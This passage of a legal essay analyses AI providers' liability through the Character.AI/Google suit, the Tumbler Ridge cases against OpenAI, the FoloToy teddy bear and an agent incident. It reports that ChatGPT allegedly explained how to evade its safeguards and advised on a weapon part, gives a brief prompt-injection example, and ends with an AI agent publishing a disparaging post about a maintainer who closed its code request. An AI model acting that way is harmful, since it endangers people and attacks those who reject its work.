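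Kagan reasoned that Mexico hadn't named a single rogue dealer or illegal sale. The gunmakers sold to independent distributors, so the dealers were "two levels down", and Mexico gave no reason to think the gunmakers followed what individual dealers did. The gunmakers also treated honest and dishonest dealers alike. Kagan wrote that failing to act rarely counts as aiding and abetting unless the defendant has a separate duty to act.

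Both opinions contrast the defendants with Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy that lost in the Supreme Court in 1943. The average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. Direct Sales sold one small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, so one month's supply would have lasted an average doctor at least 25 years. The company gave him discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, even though the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it.

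After *Taamneh*, lower courts disagreed about how much a plaintiff had to prove about a defendant's intent. Freshfields' *What exactly is Aiding and Abetting anyway?* (2025) concludes that *Smith & Wesson* makes intent matter whether the plaintiff complains of an act or a failure to act. The defendant must want the wrong to succeed.

### The link between Google and the app

Sewell Setzer III, a Florida boy, began using Character.AI in April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14. The app lets people talk with AI characters, some based on fictional people. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he became addicted to it, that characters had sexual conversations with him, and that the one he had fallen in love with encouraged his suicide. In October 2024, she sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google.

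Google didn't run Character.AI, and the case against it depended on its history with the app's founders. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025) recounts that history as Garcia alleged it. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas worked at Google on LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation. In 2021, they asked to release it to the public, and Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November and founded Character Technologies, which launched Character.AI about a year later.

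In May 2023, the new company became a customer of Google Cloud, which rents out computing power. In exchange, Google received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. In August 2024, after Sewell's death, Google licensed the company's model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired both founders. Shazeer became a co-lead of Gemini, Google's main AI model, according to Fortune (2026).

Garcia also alleged that the model behind Character.AI "was invented and initially built at Google". Insurance Journal's *Teen's Suicide Turns Mother Against Google, AI Chatbot Startup* (2025) reported that a Google spokesman, José Castañeda, denied that Google had ever played a role in designing or managing Character.AI's model and called the two companies "completely separate".

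### From internal research to actual knowledge

Judge Anne Conway ruled on 21 May 2025 on the defendants' motions to dismiss, so she had to take Garcia's factual allegations as true.

Conway required actual knowledge for aiding and abetting. Constructive knowledge and recklessness aren't enough, so a bank isn't liable merely for ignoring red flags on a customer's account. But a plaintiff can prove actual knowledge indirectly. Conway cited a suit against Wells Fargo over a Ponzi scheme, in which the bank's fraud investigator had looked into the fraudster's accounts and quickly concluded that something unusual was going on.

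The evidence of Google's knowledge was its employees' research on the dangers of its language models. Some employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's text, because people are used to words coming from a person. Conway held that these warnings, if Garcia's account was true, could support an inference that Google actually knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product.

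That is a long inference, because the Wells Fargo investigator had looked at the fraudster's own accounts, while Google's researchers had studied Google's models. Their warnings show that Google knew Character.AI was defective only if the app had the same flaw and Google knew that nobody had fixed it. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that Conway couldn't yet consider evidence of fixes that either company made after 2021, and that such evidence might have changed the result.

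Conway also didn't require Google to have known about Sewell, because the wrong in question was distributing a defective product. Knowledge of a product's defect falls between general and specific knowledge, since it concerns one company's product but no particular victim. It would be fairly easy to prove against a model provider, because providers test their models for dangerous behaviour and often publish the results. A plaintiff could cite a provider's own safety report to show that the provider knew about a flaw in an operator's product.

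### Cloud computing as assistance

Citing *Taamneh*, Conway accepted that generic, routine business services don't count as substantial assistance, but she thought Google's services were different. Garcia alleged that Character.AI "wouldn't be a product" without the specialised chips Google supplied. According to Conway, Google offered these services only to highly sophisticated customers and adapted them to Character Technologies' needs, whereas Twitter had given ISIS the same service as everyone else. Garcia also stressed how much Google helped, for how long, and how close the two companies were.

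Google asked for permission to appeal immediately, and two technology trade associations, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress (2025), supported it in a brief. They argued that *Taamneh* requires intentional participation in the wrong itself, and that selling cloud services isn't participation. They wrote that the "customization" appeared to mean only that Character Technologies had picked and configured tools from Google's public catalogue, as any business customer does. They argued that if this were enough, companies such as Cloudflare, which speeds up websites, and Stripe, which processes payments, would face similar claims, although these companies can't review how customers use their services at scale.

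The objection grew stronger when the Supreme Court decided *Smith & Wesson*, about two weeks after Conway's order. In that order, Conway considered what Google knew and how it helped, but not whether Google wanted the app to harm anyone. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), a statement to a US Senate subcommittee, Garcia herself says the companies treated her son as "collateral damage" in a race for profit, which describes recklessness better than a wish to hurt children.

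The best reply is that the case against Google rested on more than cloud services. Google had employed the people who built the app, allegedly studied the flaw, and decided not to release their earlier chatbot. It then supplied their new company with computing power and took a financial stake in it. Twitter had no comparable relationship with ISIS.

Two other rulings after *Taamneh* support this distinction. In *Bonacasa v. Standard Chartered*, US officials had shown a bank evidence that its customer, a Pakistani fertiliser company, supplied material for 80% of the homemade bombs used against American troops in Afghanistan. The bank then gave the company a specially structured loan to increase production of that material. In *Zobay v. MTN*, a telecoms company had formed a joint venture with a front for Iran's Revolutionary Guards and supplied it with services that weren't available to the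 public. Parr explains that both courts let the claims proceed because these dealings went well beyond routine service.

However, the evidence of intent was stronger in both cases than against Google. Standard Chartered paid to expand production of the dangerous material after an official warning, and MTN used a codename to hide its agreement. Conway did not describe any such warning to Google about the app's users, and the same chips can run safe or unsafe chatbots.

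Garcia could also reply that *Taamneh* interpreted a federal terrorism statute, while her claim arose under Florida law. Justice Jackson wrote separately in *Taamneh* that its principles don't necessarily carry over to other contexts. But Conway herself relied on *Taamneh*, which weakens this reply. Letting the claim go forward was defensible if the companies' shared history was as Garcia described it, but the trade associations were right if Google was only renting out chips.

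### Creating a risk and controlling it

Conway's negligence ruling came closer to the knowledge-and-ability rule. Garcia argued that the companies had a special relationship with Sewell because Character Technologies controlled the app. Conway found no authority for this, since a special duty to prevent suicide normally depends on physical custody, as in a hospital. But Florida law also imposes a duty on anyone whose conduct creates a foreseeable risk to others, if they can control that risk. She held that the defendants knew about the app's risks, created a foreseeable danger by releasing it, and could control that danger.

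This version of the rule applies only to a party that helped create the risk, so it wouldn't cover the swimmer on the dock. It fits Character Technologies well but Google rather badly, because Google hadn't released the app. Conway discussed the defendants as a group and didn't explain how Google could have controlled the risk. Google could presumably have refused to supply computing power, but Character Technologies might then have bought it from a competitor.

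A duty of this kind might also help a later plaintiff with the problem of inaction in *Taamneh*, where the relatives hadn't identified any independent duty to act. Conway didn't make that connection.

### Google as a parts supplier

Garcia also had a theory based on strict liability, which doesn't depend on knowledge or carelessness. Under Florida law, a company that makes a component is liable if the component is defective and causes harm, or if the company substantially participates in building the component into the finished product and this makes the product defective and harmful.

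Conway held that Google wouldn't be a component supplier if Character Technologies had merely used similar technology that Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design. Conway treated Google's provision of cloud services as participation in building the model into the app. She treated the model's humanlike manner as the alleged defect.

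She contrasted Google with a company that designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn. Another Florida judge had found that the company didn't participate substantially in putting the seats into the cars. The comparison seems to hurt Garcia's case, because designing seats with a carmaker looks like closer involvement in the finished product than renting out chips.

Eric Goldman's blog warns that this reasoning could make any company that supplies a language model strictly liable for harm done by other firms' products that use it. Model providers might respond by selling only their own products. The worry is reasonable, because a model is a much more obvious component of an operator's agent than cloud computing. But the plaintiff would still have to show that the model was defective. If a bookkeeping agent pays a forged invoice because the model followed an instruction hidden in the document,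 the victim could call that a defect in the model. The provider would reply that the operator shouldn't have let software send payments without a person's approval.

The plaintiff would also have to show that the model is a product. Conway treated Character.AI as a product only for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, and not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The blog calls this distinction illusory, because nobody can discuss the app's defects without discussing what the app does. The distinction would be even harder to apply to a model sold through an API, which returns little except text. If the theory succeeded, a provider that had never monitored its customers would be as liable as one that had.

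### The settlement

In July 2025, Garcia filed an amended complaint with more detail about how Google had allegedly aided Character Technologies, according to MLex's *Florida parents file amended US complaint against Character Technologies, Google* (2025). Two weeks later, Conway refused to allow an immediate appeal. She reasoned that the case would continue even if the companies won the appeal, and that the appeals court would have to examine the factual allegations, according to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025).

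Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed to settle the case before trial, according to a filing of 7 January 2026 reported in Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause. The companies also agreed to settle related suits in Colorado, New York and Texas. The court documents didn't disclose the terms, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit alleging chatbot pushed teen* (2026).

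So no court decided whether Google had built any part of the model, knew that the app was dangerous, or had adapted its cloud services for Character Technologies. Conway decided only that Garcia's allegations, if true, were enough for the case to continue. Other judges may find her reasoning persuasive, but a trial court's order doesn't bind them.

### Standard service or tailored relationship

A model provider facing a similar claim would argue that it sells the same service to everyone. That argument fits a small operator who signs up online, accepts the standard terms and uses the same model as thousands of others. It is weaker for a large operator with a negotiated contract, a specially trained version of the model and help from the provider's engineers in writing prompts. If the provider has also invested in the operator, the relationship starts to resemble the one Garcia alleged between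 Google and Character Technologies.

NetChoice and Chamber of Progress are right that a customer's choices shouldn't count as special treatment by the supplier. An operator that picks a model and writes its own instructions has only configured a standard service. Tailoring by the provider should matter only if it makes the harm easier. If an operator's voice agent defrauds pensioners, reserving extra computing capacity for that operator helps it make more calls, but the provider might do the same for an honest call centre. If the provider knew about the fraud and switched off the fraud filter for that operator, that would be much better evidence that the provider meant to help.

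The hardest case is a standard service sold to a known wrongdoer. Suppose a provider's staff confirm that an operator with an ordinary account is running romance scams, and they leave the account open. The provider has specific knowledge and could close the account in minutes, but it has given the operator no special treatment. Kagan wrote in *Smith & Wesson* that it was "far from clear" that selling to known rogue dealers on the usual terms could ever be aiding and abetting. Sotomayor's concurrence in *Cox* is more favourable to the victims, because it allows a court to infer intent from near-certain knowledge. Under the Florida test that Conway applied, the victims would have a reasonable claim unless the judge decided that API access was a routine service.

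If the scammer had bought access through a reseller, the provider could also argue that, like the gunmakers, it was two levels away from the wrongdoer. But the provider may have the scammer's requests in its own logs, whereas the gunmakers rarely learned which dealers were selling to traffickers.

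## OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Garcia had to infer what Google knew about Character.AI from Google employees' research on Google's own models. The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge cases are in a stronger position, because OpenAI admits that it reviewed a ChatGPT user's account in June 2025 and closed it without telling the police. Eight months later, that user killed eight people in a small town in northern British Columbia. Victims' families, survivors and the province are suing OpenAI for failing to report her. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI had a duty to do so.

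### What OpenAI admits and what it disputes

OpenAI gave its version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February 2026. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the account and that people had then reviewed it to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI concluded that she had broken the rules and banned the account, but did not refer it because the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

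The user then opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who come back, but according to O'Leary, the company discovered the new account only after the attacker's name became public. It then referred the account to the police.

On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old attacker killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, where she killed five students and an educational assistant and then herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

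The two sides disagree about what happened inside OpenAI in June 2025. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' allegations that OpenAI's system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", that an internal safety team recommended giving the chat logs to the police, and that the company's leaders vetoed this. The plaintiffs also say that two employees who reviewed the account believed the user posed a credible threat of serious physical harm, according to McIntyre's *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (2026).

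The plaintiffs also claim that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, made the decision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had any part in it. His denial does not address whether anyone recommended calling the police. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported after the shooting that employees debated doing so.

A debate and an overruled recommendation would be quite different evidence of what OpenAI knew. If the reviewers discussed the user and decided she was probably fantasising, OpenAI had worrying facts but didn't believe she was dangerous. If two trained reviewers concluded that she was dangerous and their managers disagreed, a court would have to decide whose belief counts as the company's knowledge.

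### The threshold for telling the police

O'Leary's letter implies that OpenAI looked for a target, a means and a time under its old criteria. OpenAI says it has since made the criteria "more flexible" because a user may be dangerous without discussing any of these with ChatGPT.

The requirement that a threat be imminent probably mattered most. OpenAI closed the account eight months before the attack, so a reviewer looking for an attack in the next few days might have applied the rule correctly and still missed the danger. Requiring imminence makes sense before sending armed police to someone's house that night, but it works badly for a person whose plans develop over months. A report about such a person could lead to a milder response, such as a visit from a mental health worker.

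OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes its current procedure. Automated systems flag conversations, and trained staff review each flagged exchange with the surrounding conversation and the user's past behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case to investigators, who assess the risk against structured criteria. The company notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The standard still includes the word "imminent", but O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police under the new protocol if it discovered it today.

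It isn't clear when the new protocol took effect. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun working with outside experts "several months ago", which suggests that some of the changes came before the shooting. Global News asked the company for the date and got no answer. The date could matter in court, because US evidence rules generally stop plaintiffs from using safety improvements made after an injury to prove negligence. If OpenAI relaxed its criteria in the autumn of 2025, the plaintiffs can tell a jury about it and ask why nobody applied the new criteria to accounts recently banned for violence.

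Solomon asked for such a review in March 2026. He wanted OpenAI to recheck every message it had flagged in the past year and decide whether to send it to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), according to Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. OpenAI had already promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on how sensitive its automated filters are.

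In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and didn't say which countries were involved or how many referrals led to arrests. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, according to O'Leary's letter, so the rate is at most about one referral per million users in three months. Referrals are therefore rare, but the rate doesn't show whether OpenAI is reporting the right people.

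OpenAI gives more exact figures for some other reports. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026. Federal law requires these reports. The page also lists 28 emergency requests for user data from governments. Police can make such a request only about somebody they already have a reason to investigate, so this count is little evidence of how often OpenAI alerts police on its own initiative. The company has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but hasn't committed to publishing referral counts by country or error rates.

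One of the two cases that OpenAI linked to as evidence of success also shows how a referral can harm the user. OpenAI told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer who had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. The FBI passed the information to Brazil, where the authorities held the farmer for 54 days before releasing him with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and complains that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The report may have saved the child's life, but nobody has proved the case against the farmer, and his messages could be misleading without the replies.

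In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, Sharon Polsky, president of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, says OpenAI wasn't necessarily obliged to volunteer information to the government. She questions how far companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state".

### Forty-one suits

In April 2026, families of the victims filed seven suits against OpenAI in California, where the company has its headquarters. Teachers, students and a principal who were at the school filed thirty more on 2 September. British Columbia and the local school board sued on 21 September, and by November there were 41 cases.

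Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, found that the eight claims in the province's complaint match, word for word and in the same order, the first eight in *Stacey v. Altman*, a suit by the educational assistant's family. The province wants OpenAI to pay for policing, health care, counselling, and demolishing and replacing the school. It relies on California common law, whereas its suits against the tobacco and opioid industries each relied on a special statute. US courts often refuse to let governments recover the cost of ordinary public services from whoever caused an emergency, which is probably why the complaint repeatedly calls the province's costs "extraordinary, non-recurring".

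OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia. In its September motions, it said they involve the province's police, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The families and survivors answered on 5 November that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California, and that under British Columbia's wrongful death rules, some families could recover little more than funeral costs. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, who is hearing the cases, doesn't appear to have ruled on this yet. If she sends them to Canada, a court there would have to decide how much weight to give California's law on warnings, the basis of the main claim.

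On 18 November, OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Corley to dismiss all 41 suits on their merits.

### Failure to warn

The main claim relies on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the university's hospital in Berkeley that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They held him briefly and let him go because he seemed rational. The psychologist's superior ordered that nobody take further steps to confine him. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

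The California Supreme Court held that therapists must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim if they determine that a patient poses a serious danger of violence, or should have determined it by the standards of their profession. Reasonable care might mean warning the victim or telling the police. The court based this exception to the usual no-duty rule on the therapist's special relationship with the patient.

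*Tarasoff* therefore requires either that the therapist concluded someone was dangerous or that a competent professional would have. Therapists can be judged against their profession's training and practice, but people who review chat logs for AI companies have no comparable standard, so it would be hard to prove what they should have concluded. The plaintiffs avoid this problem by alleging that OpenAI's reviewers did conclude that the user was dangerous. If that is true, the case looks much like *Tarasoff*, including a superior who stopped further action.

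The duty to warn requires the ability to give a warning that would do some good, and later California law has interpreted this narrowly. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had said he would kill some child in his neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn the police, local parents or the offender's mother, because he hadn't threatened anybody in particular. Under a 1985 statute, therapists could be held liable for failing to warn only if the patient had made a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

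The plaintiffs' biggest legal problem may be showing that the June 2025 chats identified likely victims. If the chats were about shooting people in general, a licensed therapist who heard the same things might have had no duty to warn anyone. The claim is much stronger if they were about the school or the shooter's family. The plaintiffs can correctly argue that telling the police about a named user is more practical than warning a whole neighbourhood, but *Thompson* also rejected a claim about failing to tell the police.

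OpenAI answered in November that *Tarasoff* doesn't apply to it because neither the company nor ChatGPT is a "licensed psychotherapist" under California law. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, had argued three weeks earlier that ChatGPT served as something like a therapist for some users, including the attacker. The lack of a licence is a good answer to a claim under the statute, but a less complete answer to the reasoning in the 1976 *Tarasoff* decision, which relied on the relationship between therapist and patient. California's courts have also recognised special relationships outside medicine, such as the one between universities and their students in 2018.

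OpenAI also has newer evidence. In an unredacted version of its motion, made public on 7 December, it says that ChatGPT refused the attacker's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). By repeatedly referring the attacker to professionals, ChatGPT was evidently not holding itself out as one. But the same figures help the plaintiffs on knowledge, because OpenAI's own software treated this user's messages as unacceptable or distressed more than two thousand times. Although a model's refusal doesn't establish what any employee believed, it leaves a record, and a jury may well ask why 1,800 refusals didn't bring the account to a person's attention sooner.

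I think a court that wanted to recognise a duty would struggle to base it on ChatGPT's resemblance to a therapist, because millions of people confide in ChatGPT and nobody at OpenAI reads most of what they write.

A narrower duty, limited to accounts the company has reviewed for violence, would be easier to defend. It would also apply only to companies that carry out such reviews.

Even if OpenAI had a duty to intervene, the plaintiffs would have to show that a report would have made a difference. The RCMP would have had to take the report seriously, find the user and act in a way that still had an effect eight months later.

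### Negligent entrustment

A person who lends a car to someone they know is drunk can be liable for the crash. This is negligent entrustment, which covers anyone who supplies a thing to a person they know, or have reason to know, is likely to use it dangerously. In 2012, a Missouri mother called a gun shop and begged the staff not to sell a gun to her mentally ill daughter. Two days later the shop sold the daughter a gun, and she killed her father with it that day. Missouri's Supreme Court let the mother sue the shop for negligent entrustment.

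British Columbia alleges that OpenAI supplied ChatGPT again to someone it had already banned for violent misuse. This claim requires the supplier to have known about the user, but the only ability it requires is being able to withhold the product. The limits on *Tarasoff* don't matter here because the supplier doesn't have to identify a victim or call the police.

OpenAI apparently didn't know it was dealing with the same person, which weakens this theory. The gun shop had the daughter's name and saw her at the counter, while a banned ChatGPT user can return with a new email address. The plaintiffs would have to prove that OpenAI had reason to know, perhaps because its detection system had enough information to match the two accounts. *Doe v. OpenAI* fits the theory better because an employee allegedly restored the same account that the system had deactivated.

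Courts would also have to accept that one person can entrust a chatbot to another, which Sharma lists as untested. The attacker killed people with a gun, so the plaintiffs also need to connect ChatGPT to the shooting. Reporting by the magazine *Mother Jones* may help them. According to The Canadian Press, the magazine reported that the chatbot praised an ammunition device the attacker had made on a 3D printer as "super cute" and later advised her on improving it. The magazine also reported that ChatGPT told her how to get around its safeguards. OpenAI says that the plaintiffs have quoted the conversations selectively.

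### Negligent undertaking

Under the usual American rule on voluntary undertakings, a person who takes on a task they should recognise as necessary for someone else's safety must do it with reasonable care. If they are careless, they are liable when the carelessness increased the danger, when they had taken over a duty that another party owed to the victim, or when someone relied on them and was harmed as a result.

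The province alleges that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect threats and refer them to the police, and then did so carelessly. This theory requires less proof of what OpenAI knew about the attacker than *Tarasoff* does, because careless monitoring can itself be the breach. OpenAI's ability to act is also easier to show, since it had reviewers, a referral procedure and a decision to make.

Reliance is much harder to prove. The RCMP presumably didn't scale back its own work in Tumbler Ridge because it expected OpenAI to watch for killers, and few parents at the school would have known that OpenAI reviewed chats. It is also hard to argue that the review made anyone less safe than if OpenAI had never looked. The plaintiffs might do better to argue that banning the user without reporting her angered her or drove her to hide what she was doing, but they would need evidence.

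OpenAI's detailed description of how it refers threats dates from April 2026, so nobody could have relied on it before the shooting, but it could support a claim over a later attack. A company that wanted to avoid liability based on its promises would promise as little as possible, which would leave the public knowing less about what it does.

### Aiding and abetting

The suits also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting a mass shooting, on the theory that it kept supplying ChatGPT to the user while knowing what the user was planning. Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge, substantial help and, after *Smith & Wesson*, probably an intent for the wrongful act to succeed. It does not require the ability to prevent the harm.

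The claim is stronger than the one against Google in one respect, because ChatGPT allegedly advised the attacker herself, so the plaintiffs don't have to trace the help through another company's product. It is very weak on intent, since OpenAI banned her first account and its software refused many of her requests. According to Sharma, the complaint pleads knowledge and intent "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something a plaintiff believes but can't yet prove directly. Even the plaintiffs' harshest allegation, that OpenAI treated deaths as "an acceptable cost of protecting the corporate brand", describes indifference to the attack rather than a desire for it to happen.

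What OpenAI knew in June 2025 also predates any help ChatGPT gave on the second account. Unless an employee saw the later conversations, the plaintiffs have to argue that the company's earlier knowledge carried over to an account it hadn't connected with the shooter.

### The First Amendment

In its November motion, OpenAI also argues that conversations with chatbots deserve the same constitutional protection as books and video games. Courts have usually rejected suits that blame violence on entertainment. After a 1997 school shooting in Kentucky, for example, the victims' parents unsuccessfully sued the makers of video games and films that the killer had enjoyed.

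The protection has limits. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers after a murderer followed its instructions. The publisher had conceded, for purposes of the motion, that it intended criminals to use the book. Without a comparable concession, OpenAI is in a better position than Paladin, though detailed help with a weapon would look more like the manual than like a video game. Courts also have not settled whether a model's output counts as speech. Conway declined to say that it did at the same stage of Garcia's case.

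The First Amendment defence fits some of the claims much better than others. It is plainly relevant to the claim that ChatGPT gave harmful advice, because that claim is about what ChatGPT wrote. The failure-to-warn claim is about what OpenAI didn't tell the police, and the company could have called them without changing anything ChatGPT wrote.

### The chat logs

The strength of most of these claims depends on what the attacker wrote, which OpenAI fought to keep out of public view. British Columbia's attorney general said in September that the company had refused to share the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI has also gone to court in the province to challenge an order from the provincial privacy commissioner for documents about the shooting (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler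 Ridge shooting*).

On 3 December, Corley ordered the release of the logs quoted in the court papers, with narrow redactions. OpenAI had opposed release, citing British Columbia's privacy law, the RCMP's investigation and the Stored Communications Act, a US statute that restricts the disclosure of electronic communications. Corley found that the company hadn't shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. The police hadn't asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it. Much of the material had already appeared in the press. She withheld conversations containing tactical advice or instructions for making weapons and explosives, and told the two sides to propose how to file those under seal.

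Corley described ChatGPT's responses to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues" as a central issue in the cases, which suggests she is interested in what the chatbot said as well as in the lack of a report to police. As Faisal (2026) notes in *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*, her order doesn't decide whether OpenAI is liable. The plaintiffs were due to file amended complaints quoting the logs at length on 8 December, so the arguments about knowledge may soon become much more specific.

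### A closed account and an open danger

OpenAI could argue that it met a simple version of the knowledge-and-ability rule, because it learned that a user was misusing its service and banned her. But the ban kept her off ChatGPT only until she opened another account, and it did nothing about the danger she posed outside ChatGPT.

The plaintiffs claim that an update in autumn 2025 made it easier for the attacker to get violent material. OpenAI replies that the new version kept steering her towards safety, that she complained about it and said she would use other AI tools, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. If OpenAI's account is right, ChatGPT's safeguards worked as intended and she still carried out the attack. Refusing requests or banning a user prevents harm that depends on the model, as a flood of AI-written scam emails might. When a user may be planning a shooting,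 only people outside the company can intervene, and they won't know about the danger if the company bans the user without reporting it.

The plaintiffs' evidence of knowledge comes largely from OpenAI's own safety work. A filter flagged the account, employees read it, and someone decided whether to contact the police. In a woman's lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman was planning, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence is much harder to make in the Tumbler Ridge cases, because OpenAI employees examined the account and considered the risk of violence.

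As in *Doe v. OpenAI*, there was no operator between OpenAI and the attacker, so the company had her account and both sides of her conversations. If she had used a companionship app that another firm built on OpenAI's API, OpenAI might have seen the same messages without knowing who wrote them. It could have refused to answer or alerted the app's maker, but it would probably have had no name to give the police.

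## Agents built on a model provider's API

Courts have said very little about providers whose models reach the public through an operator's product, so the best evidence of how the knowledge-and-ability rule would apply to them comes from incidents.

### The teddy bear

Kumma is a talking teddy bear that FoloToy, a Singapore company, sold for $99. In 2025 it ran by default on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which FoloToy accessed through the API. Kumma could only talk, so it was more a chatbot than an agent, but the companies had the usual roles, with FoloToy as the operator and OpenAI as the model provider.

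*Trouble in Toyland* (2025), the annual toy safety report from the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, describes tests of the bear and three other AI toys. Some of the four would discuss sexually explicit topics in depth or advise a child on where to find matches or knives. The report came out on 13 November, according to Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*. OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day later, according to Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. A spokesperson confirmed to NPR that the suspension was for breaching OpenAI's policies, Michigan Public (2025) reported. FoloToy first promised to withdraw only the bear but then withdrew all its products, according to Futurism.

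The testers knew before OpenAI did, and OpenAI acted within a day of their report. The company would easily satisfy a version of the rule under which the duty begins with specific knowledge.

A parent could argue that OpenAI had constructive knowledge because a reasonable provider would have noticed a children's toy discussing sexual fetishes. Whenever the bear used GPT-4o, the conversation passed through OpenAI's servers, and FoloToy's standing instructions presumably described the model's role as a toy. OpenAI could reply that there may have been very little to notice. The testers got the most explicit answers by prompting the bear persistently, though simply, and few children would have done the same.

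The parent's argument also assumes that OpenAI knew FoloToy made toys. PIRG later tested what providers ask new developers. Futurism reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions" and required only basic details such as an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the testers meant to do with its models and whether their product was for minors. The testers then built an imitation AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each.

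In December 2025, Ars Technica asked OpenAI about another toy maker, Alilo. OpenAI said it was investigating the company, including whether Alilo was sending traffic through its API. OpenAI knew the company's name and what its product was, but couldn't immediately say whether it was a customer. There may be an innocent explanation, such as Alilo buying access through a contractor or reseller. But according to Fox Business, OpenAI says that its rules apply to every API developer and that it monitors and enforces them. OpenAI can't apply a rule about children's products very well if it doesn't know which products are for children.

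Cutting off FoloToy stopped only some of the harm. The company's web portal let customers choose which model powered the bear. Landymore points out in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that the advice about knives, pills and matches came up in tests using a model from Mistral, a French AI company. OpenAI had no control over those answers. New customers couldn't get the bear because FoloToy decided to stop selling it. Unlike a recall, OpenAI's suspension presumably removed GPT-4o straight away from bears already in children's bedrooms.

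FoloToy put its toys back on sale after what it called a "full week of rigorous review". The portal now offered two versions of GPT-5.1, OpenAI's newest model at the time. Neither company answered when Landymore asked whether OpenAI had restored access. OpenAI never disclosed the terms of the suspension, so outsiders can't tell what, if anything, FoloToy had to fix.

The knowledge-and-ability rule specifies when a provider must act but not when it may resume supplying the customer. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models under a government order. Perez recounts that Anthropic restored access in stages, after training a classifier to block the method of bypassing its safeguards that had prompted the order.

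### The agent with several suppliers

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free Python charting library. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun asked to add a small change meant to make the code faster. Willison (2026) writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the code was clearly AI-generated and that Shambaugh closed the request. The agent behind the account replied with a link to a blog post it had written about him. The AI Incident Database entry *MJ Rathbun*, titled with the name the agent used, records that the post accused Shambaugh of bias and "gatekeeping" and contained claims he disputes.

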